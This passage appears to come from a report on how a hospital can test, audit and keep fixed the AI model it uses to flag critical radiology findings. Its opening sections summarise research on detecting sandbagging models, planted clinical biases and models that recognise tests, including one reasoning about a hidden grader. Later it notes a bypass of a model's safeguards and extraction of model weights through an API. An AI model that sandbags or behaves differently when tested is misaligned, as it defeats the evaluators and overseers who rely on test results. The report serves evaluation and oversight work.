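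Deception probes gave Cedar high scores on many tests, but the blue team did not trust the probes enough to act on this, partly because they also responded to double negatives. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train, the team fine-tuned Cedar on single worked examples. Cedar's task scores jumped, and the team changed its verdict. It classified two models correctly in this phase, but ran out of time to try the method on the task where the other sandbagger, Oak, was underperforming. When the researchers tried it afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

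Fine-tuning brought out the hidden ability in both sandbagging models, but it also raised an honest model's score on difficult science questions by 10 points, so a jump in score does not prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues suggest that training the underperformance away may be more practical than proving it was there. They give no error rates because they had only one blue team and ten models, including those from an easier practice game in which black-box methods mostly worked.

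### Clinical bias and ordinary behaviour

In *How to train your model organism*, the study closest to the hospital's situation, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to answer medical questions with one of three biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, treating young patients more aggressively, or giving Asian patients lower doses. An automated auditor was given ten examples of the biased answers and then investigated 163 of these models.

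The auditor found the race bias most easily and the age bias least easily. All three white-box tools, including SAEs, helped it find the race bias, but steering towards honesty made it worse at finding the age bias. Black-box auditing worked best on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias (a correlation of 0.79). This matters for closed models because providers often hide or summarise the reasoning trace. The auditor can still ask for an explanation in the answer, but that explanation may differ from the reasoning in the trace.

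All these experiments use faults that researchers planted by narrow training, which can leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) instead tested ordinary behaviour, with strong language models predicting whether a given edit to a prompt would change another model's response. Three tools for reading activations did not improve the predictions over reading the transcript alone, even after considerable effort to get more out of them. If the hospital wants to know whether a patient's age affects a verdict, it should change the age and run the report again, which works just as well through an API.

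### Models that recognise tests

Behavioural testing assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. The reasoning that recent models produce sometimes includes a statement that a scenario looks like a test. If a model behaves more carefully when it detects a test, the results cover only its careful behaviour. Adding more test cases of the same kind does not help, because the model can recognise those too.

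A model's activations may also show signs of test awareness that don't appear in its written output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for these signs in Claude Opus 4.6 by reading descriptions of its activations at 50 random points in each transcript. They found them in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, although the model's written output never mentioned being tested, and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. Anthropic puts the figure below 1% for ordinary use of Claude's chat service.

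Nobody can directly check these figures against whether the model thought it was being tested, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect its awareness. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more like real requests, the measured awareness fell or stayed level on every one. When they steered the activations towards or away from test awareness, the measure rose or fell accordingly. The measure is still only a rough guide. In one test, where the model could blackmail an engineer, it showed less awareness than the model openly expressed.

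Testers can use this internal evidence to decide which results to discount and to check whether making a test more realistic has helped. With a closed model, usually only the maker can collect it. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's researchers found cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the output mentioned. Customers learn of such findings only if the company publishes them. Anthropic has also released trained autoencoders for several open-weight models, so outsiders can run similar checks on those models. These tools need testing too, because Bazzani and Mossing found that longer training improved some auditing abilities and harmed others.

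Test awareness is a smaller risk for the hospital than for a laboratory that stages dramatic scenarios, because the hospital can test the model on real reports, with the same instructions and format as in daily use. It can also run the model silently on new reports for some months while staff work as before, and compare the results later. Little or nothing in the model's input then distinguishes the trial from real use. This works equally well with a closed model, as long as the provider does not change it during the trial.

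### What the hospital can check

| Check | Closed model through an API | Open-weight model on the hospital's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Count misses on 2,995 past critical reports | Yes | Yes |
| Change a patient's age, sex or ethnicity and compare verdicts | Yes | Yes |
| Run silently on new reports before anyone relies on the model | Yes | Yes |
| Prefill answers or sample raw text | Only if the API allows it | Yes |
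| Use gradients to search for wording that suppresses a flag | No, but can try wording found on an open model | Yes |
| Train a probe on the hospital's labelled reports | No | Yes |
| Read activations with an SAE or a natural language autoencoder | No | Yes, if one exists for that model or the hospital trains one |
| Fine-tune to look for hidden abilities | Only if the provider offers fine-tuning | Yes |
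| Search the training data | No | Only if the model is fully open |

The first three checks are the most relevant to the limit of 10 missed findings a year, and they are the same for both models. The hospital should do them first and spend money on white-box work only for a specific reason, such as a group of misses that changing the wording did not explain, or a suspicion that someone had planted a trigger. With a closed model, the hospital would then have to negotiate deeper access or ask the provider to investigate.

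A probe might also be useful in daily operation. The hospital could train one to recognise critical findings from the model's activations, and have a nurse read any report where the probe and the model's answer disagree. This would catch cases where the activations encode the finding but the answer is wrong. It would probably not catch a sentence that the model misread, because the probe depends on the same activations. As with the word search, staff would have to test the model and probe as one system, on reports they had not used to train the probe.

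## Getting deeper access to a closed model

An outsider can run most white-box checks on a closed model without having a copy of its weights, if the developer agrees. They can do this at the developer's office, through a special API, or on hardware that keeps the weights hidden. Few customers get this kind of access, so most depend on what auditors publish.

| Route | Who gets in | What they see | What they may publish | What the developer risks |
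|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with an evaluator | A few specialist organisations | Special model versions, reasoning traces, chosen documents | What the contract allows, often after the developer's review | Leaks, or misuse of a version without safeguards |
| On-site inspection | Auditors and regulators | Files too sensitive to send, and staff | Conclusions, with secrets removed | Visitors who pass on what they read |
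| Research API | Vetted researchers | Activations, gradients, effects of fine-tuning | Results, within the API's terms | Someone reconstructing part of the model |
| Secure computing environment | Auditors with prepared tests | Only results agreed in advance | The agreed results | Flaws in the hardware or software |
| Auditor's report | Anyone | Conclusions, often redacted | Anything | A bad verdict |

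A research API that exposes a model's internals can give what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. A researcher sends an instruction, such as "record the activations in one layer for this set of reports". The developer's computers run it and return the result, but the researcher cannot copy the weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US project based at Northeastern University, has built such a service for open-weight models, so the engineering is not the main obstacle.

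Secure environments also protect the auditor by hiding the test questions from the developer. In a secure enclave, the processor isolates the weights and the tests from both parties and releases only the agreed results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, though only on small systems that no customer uses. For on-site work, the paper cites the example of company mergers, where a "clean team" reads a rival's confidential files but takes no part in decisions that the knowledge could affect.

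### What evaluators got in 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It had API access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, and could read the raw reasoning trace (METR, 2026). OpenAI also shared other benchmark scores, answered a questionnaire about risk and described incidents from its own use of the model.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its post. Both sides informally understood that this review was about confidentiality, and METR reports changing no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

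METR obtained better terms in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers each company's most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning traces, and how staff used and monitored the models. No company could veto the report, but each could redact facts about itself. A company could also drop out before approving any disclosure, and METR would not reveal that it had left. METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor central, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so a buyer cannot use such a report to choose between providers.

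An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill can still publish an unfavorable verdict. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of how Anthropic had surveyed its staff. But readers often cannot check such a verdict. In an earlier review, METR (2025) asked Anthropic to confirm the assumptions the argument depended on, but could not publish the answers.

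Evaluators also have little time. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had eight days with two early versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The UK AI Security Institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before the model launched in 2025.

Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that evaluators now need white-box access because a model's reasoning trace may not show that the model has recognised a test.

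Government testers have also had difficulties, although Brundage and colleagues credit the UK institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, with finding problems that developers fixed before release. In September 2026, the White House asked for US review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK institute tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

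The US centre is now called CAISSI. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said in November that its staff were informally reporting to the White House, which raised concerns about its independence. The administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing models in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared, so outsiders could not see its terms.

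### Why developers limit access

Developers worry most about theft. They cannot take back stolen weights, and a thief can run them without the developer's filters. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two leading companies have already had research secrets stolen. An evaluator's version without safeguards is also dangerous if a malicious person gets access to it, since it may help with a cyberattack that the public version would refuse.

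A competitor can also copy a model without stealing the file, by training its own model on the answers. Reasoning traces make this easier because they show the intermediate steps. Even log-probabilities can reveal some of the weights. A model scores the possible next tokens by multiplying a list of internal numbers by a fixed table of weights, which is its final layer. If the list has 2,000 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, every list of 100,000 scores is a weighted sum of the same 2,000 lists. Someone who collects enough score lists can work out the 2,000 and reconstruct the table, up to a change of coordinates. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues did this to two small OpenAI models for under $20. They recovered only the final layer, and OpenAI changed its API in response.

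Some developers have also argued that deeper access is unnecessary. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

Auditors reply that they can keep secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they call it by a codename. Brundage and colleagues add that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers.

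The risk of theft is a good reason not to give auditors a copy of the weights, but a much weaker reason to refuse them an analysis that runs on the developer's own machines or an interview with the staff who approved a release. METR accepts that developers should check reports for accidental disclosures, but the company that decides what counts as a secret also benefits from removing bad news.

### Four levels of audit

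A report may be called an audit whether the team spent three weeks with an API or a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much an auditor could have found.

| Level | Typical access | Rough cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months with an API, reasoning traces, token scores and some documents; filters can be switched off | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and actual practice |
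| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with some internals, samples of training data and logs, and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years, with all weights and training data, and authority to examine any decision | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with several independent teams, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Evasion techniques nobody has thought of |

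They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers (those within about a year of the best models) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. In January 2026, they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-4 infeasible. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. They describe the cost estimates as very uncertain. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that perform such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in demand for this work.

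At AAL-1, auditors accept most of the company's statements without checking them, and their conclusions go out of date quickly. A developer can change a filter's threshold or send some requests to a different model without changing the weights. The paper therefore recommends that each certificate list the conditions it depends on and lapse when they change.

The framework covers companies that develop closed models, not hospitals that use them. An auditor could complete even an AAL-4 audit without reading any radiology reports, so a hospital would still need its own 2,995 critical cases.

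### Researchers without an invitation

Independent researchers can test a closed model through its public API, but providers' terms often forbid attempts to get around the guardrails. Researchers who try may lose their accounts or be sued. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked companies not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules on disclosing flaws, and not to suspend their accounts for such work. Brundage and colleagues support targeted protection for people who follow established good practice, as long as this protection does not leave a gap in liability for harm. A safe harbour makes black-box testing less risky for researchers but gives them no deeper access to the model.

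These researchers rely on company disclosures for outside-the-box information. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about how their models are built and used. The average was 40 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 in 2024, though some of the criteria had changed. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing, and the use and effects of their models. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which both release weights, scored below average. The index measures disclosure, so a high score does not mean a model is reliable.

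### What the law requires

A law can require a developer to publish information, report to an authority, or admit outside examiners, but only the last requirement gives anyone deeper access to the model itself.

| Law | Publish | Report to an authority | Admit examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Summary of training data | Technical documents on request; serious incidents for the riskiest models | External evaluators for the riskiest models, under the voluntary Code |
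| California SB 53 | Safety framework; report on each new model | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety framework | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Safety framework | Safety incidents | Independent audit every year from 2028 |

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers who sign the Code of Practice agree to have independent evaluators assess such a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. After release, signatories must also give some outside evaluators free access, including to reasoning traces, and must not retaliate against those who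 follow the rules, which gives these evaluators a limited form of safe harbour.

The Act exempts some open models from the duty to prepare technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model. For a model to qualify, its developer must publish the weights and information about the architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The developer must still summarise the training data and have a copyright policy. Models with systemic risk do not qualify. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that developers can hardly monitor open-weight models after release, so the Code encourages them to concentrate on safeguards and documentation beforehand.

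The California and New York laws place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California also requires these developers to disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess a new model, but they may answer that none did. Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

At the federal level, there are only promises. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House commitment to independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. But the pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing an audit (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

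None of these laws is designed for the hospital's problem. California, for example, defines catastrophic risk as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A model that misses one brain haemorrhage a week would fall far outside that definition.

### What the hospital can ask for

The hospital is a small customer. At the price of Claude Fable 5.1, sending 200,000 reports of 500 tokens each would cost about $1,000 a year, plus the charge for output tokens. An AAL-1 audit would cost at least 300 times as much, so the provider is unlikely to commission one for this contract.

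The hospital can more reasonably ask for existing documents and a few commitments:

- the fullest available version of any outside audit, with the model version, the access given, who paid, and what the provider could redact
- prompt notice of serious faults that the provider or another customer discovers
- permission to test the model aggressively and show the results to a regulator
- a promise not to train on its reports or its test cases
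- a written response when it reports a missed critical finding

A provider may refuse some of these requests. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors count it against a company when it withholds information without good reason, and the hospital can do the same. If the provider won't say which version an auditor examined, the hospital should give that audit no weight.

A national health service or a large device manufacturer could negotiate for more, such as raw reasoning traces, a version without filters, or access for an evaluator of its choice. Hospitals that buy together may gain some of this bargaining power. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to include audits in their purchasing rules, with especially strong requirements for health and defence.

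Regulators can sometimes demand access that a customer would have to negotiate. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model and can request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. The hospital has no such power over a closed model's developer. If it chose an open-weight model, it could hire an evaluator and hand over the weights without asking the developer.

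## Keeping the model in use the same as the model tested

Suppose the hospital tests a closed model in March and starts relying on it in April. Its software sends each report to a model identified only by a name, such as "gpt-4o", and nobody at the hospital can see what computes the answer. The maker can replace the weights, the software that runs them or the instructions it adds to each request without changing the name. Customers of a company that hosts open-weight models have much the same problem. A hospital that runs the weights itself controls all three, though it can still change one by accident.

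### Names that move

Many providers offer both snapshots and an alias, a general name that points to whichever snapshot the provider currently prefers. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, which had three snapshots, dated May, August and November 2024. A customer who used the alias could be moved to a new snapshot without changing its own software. Requesting a dated snapshot avoids this.

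The best-known evidence that versions of a model differ dates from 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Michaelov and colleagues report that accuracy in deciding whether a number is prime varied by up to 60% between versions, and many people took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study had at first asked only about primes, so a model that always answered "prime" would have got full marks. When they tried composite numbers, the models mostly gave one answer whatever the number, and GPT-4's usual answer had switched. They argued that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but that it had not lost an ability to recognise primes, because it had never shown one.

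This distinction matters for judging whether models are getting worse, but it doesn't help a customer whose software depends on how answers are worded. If the hospital's software looks for the word "critical" at the start of each answer, and a new version of the model begins with a polite sentence instead, the software stops flagging reports even though the model reads them as well as before.

### Same weights, different service

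A snapshot is supposed to fix the weights, but the provider can still change the software and hardware that run them. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's systems made Claude's answers worse. InfoQ (2025) summarises the company's account:

- A routing error affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August.
- A wrong setting on one type of server corrupted some answers from Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for four days, and from Sonnet 4 for nine.
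- A bug in a compiler, which translates the model's calculations into instructions for the chip, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Anthropic runs Claude on several makes of chip, and the symptoms differed between them, so users' complaints did not point to any single cause. Willison's *Anthropic* quotes the company's assurance that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load, but customers cannot check this. They got the technical explanation on 17 September, more than two weeks after the hour when the problems were worst, according to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

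A similar problem arose in spring 2026 from changes to the settings and instructions around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in its coding products. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt, the instructions that a provider puts before the user's text, asking for final answers of no more than 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from that line. A broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line four days after adding it.

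None of this affected the API, so a hospital that sent its own instructions that way would have seen no change. But the changes did reach the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit that other companies use to build products. Michaelov and colleagues add that most chat products have a hidden system prompt and that models are very sensitive to small differences in wording. So test results from a chat window may not hold for the API, or for the same chat window a month later.

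A provider can also run the same weights at lower numerical precision, which is called quantisation. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory needed and often speeds up the model, but it rounds every weight slightly. The effect is usually hard to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that classifiers trained to tell the writing of quantised models from that of the originals did no better than chance. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% at full precision and 77.8% when quantised. That drop is small, but it is larger than the hospital's entire allowance for missed findings, which is 0.1%.

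### Hosts that serve something else

Some sellers seem to supply a different model altogether. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini at a discount or in countries where the makers do not sell them. They found 17 of these services used in 187 academic papers, and tested eight models at each of three services. Eleven of the 24 failed an identity check, which compares a model's answers to probing questions with those of known models. The model sold as GPT-5 at two of the services most resembled GLM-4 9B, a small open-weight model.

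The resellers' models also did badly on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's own API and about 37% through all three resellers. The identity check still matched all three resellers' endpoints to Gemini 2.5 Flash, although one match was loose. The resellers may have run the right model with bad settings, or the check may have been wrong, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim to know which. The hospital should therefore not treat a passed identity check as evidence that the model still works.

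A hospital is unlikely to buy from such a reseller itself. But one of its contractors might, and so might the researchers whose paper persuaded the hospital to choose a particular model.

### Comparing an endpoint with the published weights

Anyone who can run an open-weight model can test whether a host is serving it faithfully. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a method that needs only text from the host:

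1. Choose about 25 prompts that resemble the real work.
2. Send each prompt to the host about ten times, with settings that let the answers vary, and save the answers.
3. Run the published weights on a trusted machine with the same prompts and settings, and save those answers too. These are the reference.
4. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token or character. Find the average count for pairs within the host's answers (H), for pairs within the reference answers (R), and for pairs with one answer from each (B). Then calculate d = H + R − 2B.
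5. Mix all the answers together, split them at random into two groups, and calculate d again. Do this 1,000 times. If the real d is larger than at least 95% of the shuffled ones, conclude that the host is serving something different.

If the host is running the reference model, an answer from the host resembles a reference answer as much as it resembles another host answer. H, R and B are then about equal, so d is close to zero. If answers agree at 12 positions on average within each group but at only 9 between the groups, d is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. The shuffling shows how often chance alone would produce a value that large.

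In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints from nine companies serving four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, even though the researchers accepted a match with either of two common precisions. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and some endpoints were further from the reference than an entirely different model would have been. Only two of the companies disclosed making such changes at the time. Each audit cost less than $1. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested, whose endpoints all passed. The code is public, so others can repeat the work.

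An endpoint that fails the test is not necessarily worse. On a programming benchmark, the size of the difference the test measured was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy. The test also misses some altered models. In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, it typically caught an altered model 77% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues set up their own endpoints, some serving the stated model and some a substitute, the test missed about 19% of the substitutions. A host is even harder to catch if it substitutes the model for only some requests. When Cai and colleagues simulated a host that sent one request in five to a quantised copy, the test flagged it about as often as it would have flagged an honest host.

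For a closed model, the method fails at step 3 because nobody outside the company has the weights to use as a trusted reference. Zhang and colleagues used the makers' own APIs as the reference, which let them test resellers but not the makers. A customer can still compare an API's answers today with answers saved earlier. This can reveal a change, but it cannot show that the original model was the one advertised.

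### Why identical inputs give different outputs

Cai and colleagues tried a simpler check, which was to send the same question to a host and a trusted machine and see whether the answers matched. They set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token, to zero, so that the model would always take the most probable one. In theory, the same input should then always produce the same output. But with 100 questions and two small open-weight models, the hosts' outputs never exactly matched the researchers' own.

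The AI company Thinking Machines explained much of this variation in September 2025. According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, it starts with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result:

(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0

0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1

In the first line, the computer loses the 0.1 when it rounds the enormous sum. A language model adds up long lists of numbers at every step. To save time, a server processes requests from several customers together in a batch, and the software may add the numbers in a different order depending on the batch's size. That size depends on how many other people are using the server. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable. The model then continues from different text, and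 the two answers diverge.

To measure the effect, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The company then rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 responses came out the same. The fix makes the model slower. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, it increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

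A hospital that runs an open-weight model can install this fix itself. With a closed model, only the provider can, and Michaelov and colleagues note that closed APIs do not offer fully repeatable output. This won't matter for most radiology reports, because the model strongly favours one verdict, but whether it flags a borderline report may depend on how busy the server is. Batch size also differs between an overnight test that sends 2,995 reports at once and daily use, when reports arrive one by one. The hospital should run at least part of its test at the pace of ordinary work and send borderline reports several times. Repeatable output would let staff reproduce a miss exactly when they investigate it, though it would not make the model more accurate.

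### Attestation

A host can offer stronger evidence than matching text by using attestation, in which secure hardware signs a statement about the software and weights it is running. The processor loads both into a secure enclave, computes a hash and signs it with a key built into the chip. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if any part of the file changes. The customer compares the signed hash with the hash of the published weights. If they match, the host is running the right file and cannot send one request in five to a different model.

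Cai and colleagues tested how much the secure mode slows a model down, using Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 processor. With 64 requests at a time, it cut total output by about 3% and delayed the first token by 16%, or 11 milliseconds. Speed is therefore a minor obstacle. It matters more that the host must choose to offer attestation and must use serving software that outsiders can inspect, because otherwise customers will not know which hash to expect. Customers must also trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the host.

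The maker of a closed model could use attestation without publishing the weights. The hospital could use the hash to check whether the model running on Friday was the one it had tested on Monday, though not to judge the model's quality. To be useful, the statement would also have to cover the filters and any hidden instructions. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no closed provider that lets users specify an exact version, commits to keeping it available and gives trustworthy assurances that it has done so.

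### Retirement and government orders

Even a provider that never changes a snapshot will eventually withdraw it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets out how much warning customers get:

| Type of model | Minimum notice |
|---|---|
| Generally available | 6 months |
| Specialised variants, such as those tuned for chat or coding | 3 months |
| Preview models | Much shorter, "such as 2 weeks" |

OpenAI may retire a model sooner for safety or compliance reasons. In some cases, a customer may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity, but the customer has to ask the sales team. The hospital could count on this option only if its contract included it.

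OpenAI announced on 11 June 2026 that it will shut down the original GPT-5 snapshot, dated 7 August 2025, on 11 December, 16 months after the snapshot's date. A hospital that had spent four months testing it would have had a year of use. The recommended replacement, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a different model and needs a new test. Fine-tuned versions disappear with the model they were built on, and studies that used that model can no longer be repeated. OpenAI also plans to close its Evals platform, on which customers could run their tests, on 30 November 2026, so the hospital should keep its test set in its own files.

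A government can remove a model without notice. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a US export control order covering both. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers that day. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued the order and that other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known use of US export controls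 against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Some US organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June.

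In the nearly three weeks that Fable 5 was unavailable, the hospital would have produced about 10,000 reports, about 500 of them with critical findings. Without a substitute, staff would have had to read them all. The service was also slightly different when it returned, because Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report and also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. When the classifier blocks a request, the service notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. A radiology report is unlikely to set off a cybersecurity filter, but if one did, a model the hospital had never tested would read it.

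An order to a provider does not disable weights already on the hospital's own machines, although a government could still make it illegal to use them.

### A procedure for each kind of model

The hospital needs to use a fixed version of the model, record what ran, check regularly for unannounced changes, and repeat the full test when something changes. How it does this depends on who runs the model.

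| Step | Closed model, maker's API | Open-weight model, another company's servers | Open-weight model, hospital's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the version | Request a dated snapshot, never an alias | Name the model file and precision in the contract | Keep a copy of the weights |
| Record what ran | Log the model name returned, time, settings and full instructions | The same, plus attestation if the host offers it | Record the hash of the weights, and the versions of the software and hardware |
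| Check for silent changes | Run a small fixed test set daily and compare with saved answers | The same, plus Model Equality Testing against the published weights | Check the hash at every start; run the small set after every update |
| Repeat the full test | For a new snapshot, or a change nobody can explain | For a new host, model or precision | For new weights or precision, or an update that alters verdicts |

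For the small set, staff might choose 300 past critical reports, including plenty of borderline ones. Sending them to Claude Fable 5.1 would cost about $1.50 a day, plus the cost of the output. Staff should first run the set several times in one week to learn how many verdicts change when nothing else has. If a later fault alters 1% of verdicts on similar reports, the set has a 95% chance of including at least one affected report. If the fault instead adds two misses per 1,000 critical reports, which would triple the miss rate of a model at the hospital's limit, that chance is only 45%. Repeating the same 300 reports every day does little to improve it, so a month of daily checks that find no fault cannot replace the full test.

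The work involved in repeating the full test depends on what the model produces. If it gives only a yes or no, a program can compare the 2,995 verdicts with the labels staff have already assigned, and a retest costs about $15 plus the charge for output. If it also writes a sentence about what was found and how urgent it is, someone has to judge each answer. At five minutes each, 2,995 answers take about 250 hours, or a little over six weeks of full-time work for one person. Six months' notice leaves plenty of time for that. With two weeks' notice, the hospital would need at least four people working on it full time.

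To prepare for a withdrawal like the one in June, the hospital needs a second model that it has already tested, which adds another 250 hours at the start. The second model should come from a different maker or run on the hospital's own machines, so that one order or fault is less likely to remove both. Greenberg Traurig advises companies in this position to check aliases, routing and automatic fallbacks for any path that still leads to the suspended model, and to record when access stopped and which model took over. Staff will need that record to work out which model read a given report.

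A hospital that runs its own weights can choose when to spend the 250 hours, but it cannot keep the whole system unchanged forever, because the serving software needs security updates and the hardware wears out. It can first install each update on a spare machine and run the small set. If any verdict changes by more than the usual variation, it can do the full test before switching over.

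## Fine-tuning a closed model and an open one

Suppose the hospital has written the best instructions it can and the model still misses one critical finding in 200. Staff could fine-tune it on the hospital's own reports, but that would create a new, untested version, so they would have to repeat the full test. With a closed model, the provider also decides whether the hospital may fine-tune, and OpenAI has been withdrawing the option since May 2026.

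### How the training works

Supervised fine-tuning uses inputs paired with correct answers. The hospital would supply past reports, each labelled "critical" or "not critical". For each one, the training software computes a loss and then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it:

loss = −ln p(correct answer)

The loss is 0.51 if the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.6, and 0.01 if the probability is 0.99. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* recommends starting with 50 good examples and rethinking the task if they make no difference. A model starts to memorise the examples after too many passes over them, so it helps to save checkpoints and go back to an earlier one.

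Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Let g⁺ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer, and g⁻ the same for the rejected one. Then:

loss = −ln σ(β(g⁺ − g⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The loss in direct preference optimization (DPO) falls as the model makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and the constant β controls how far the model can move from its starting point. Google's announcement *Preference tuning now available for Gemini 2.5 Flash models on Vertex AI* recommends supervised training first, then DPO. The method suits matters of style, such as how blunt a summary should be, where people find it easier to pick the better answer than to write a perfect one.

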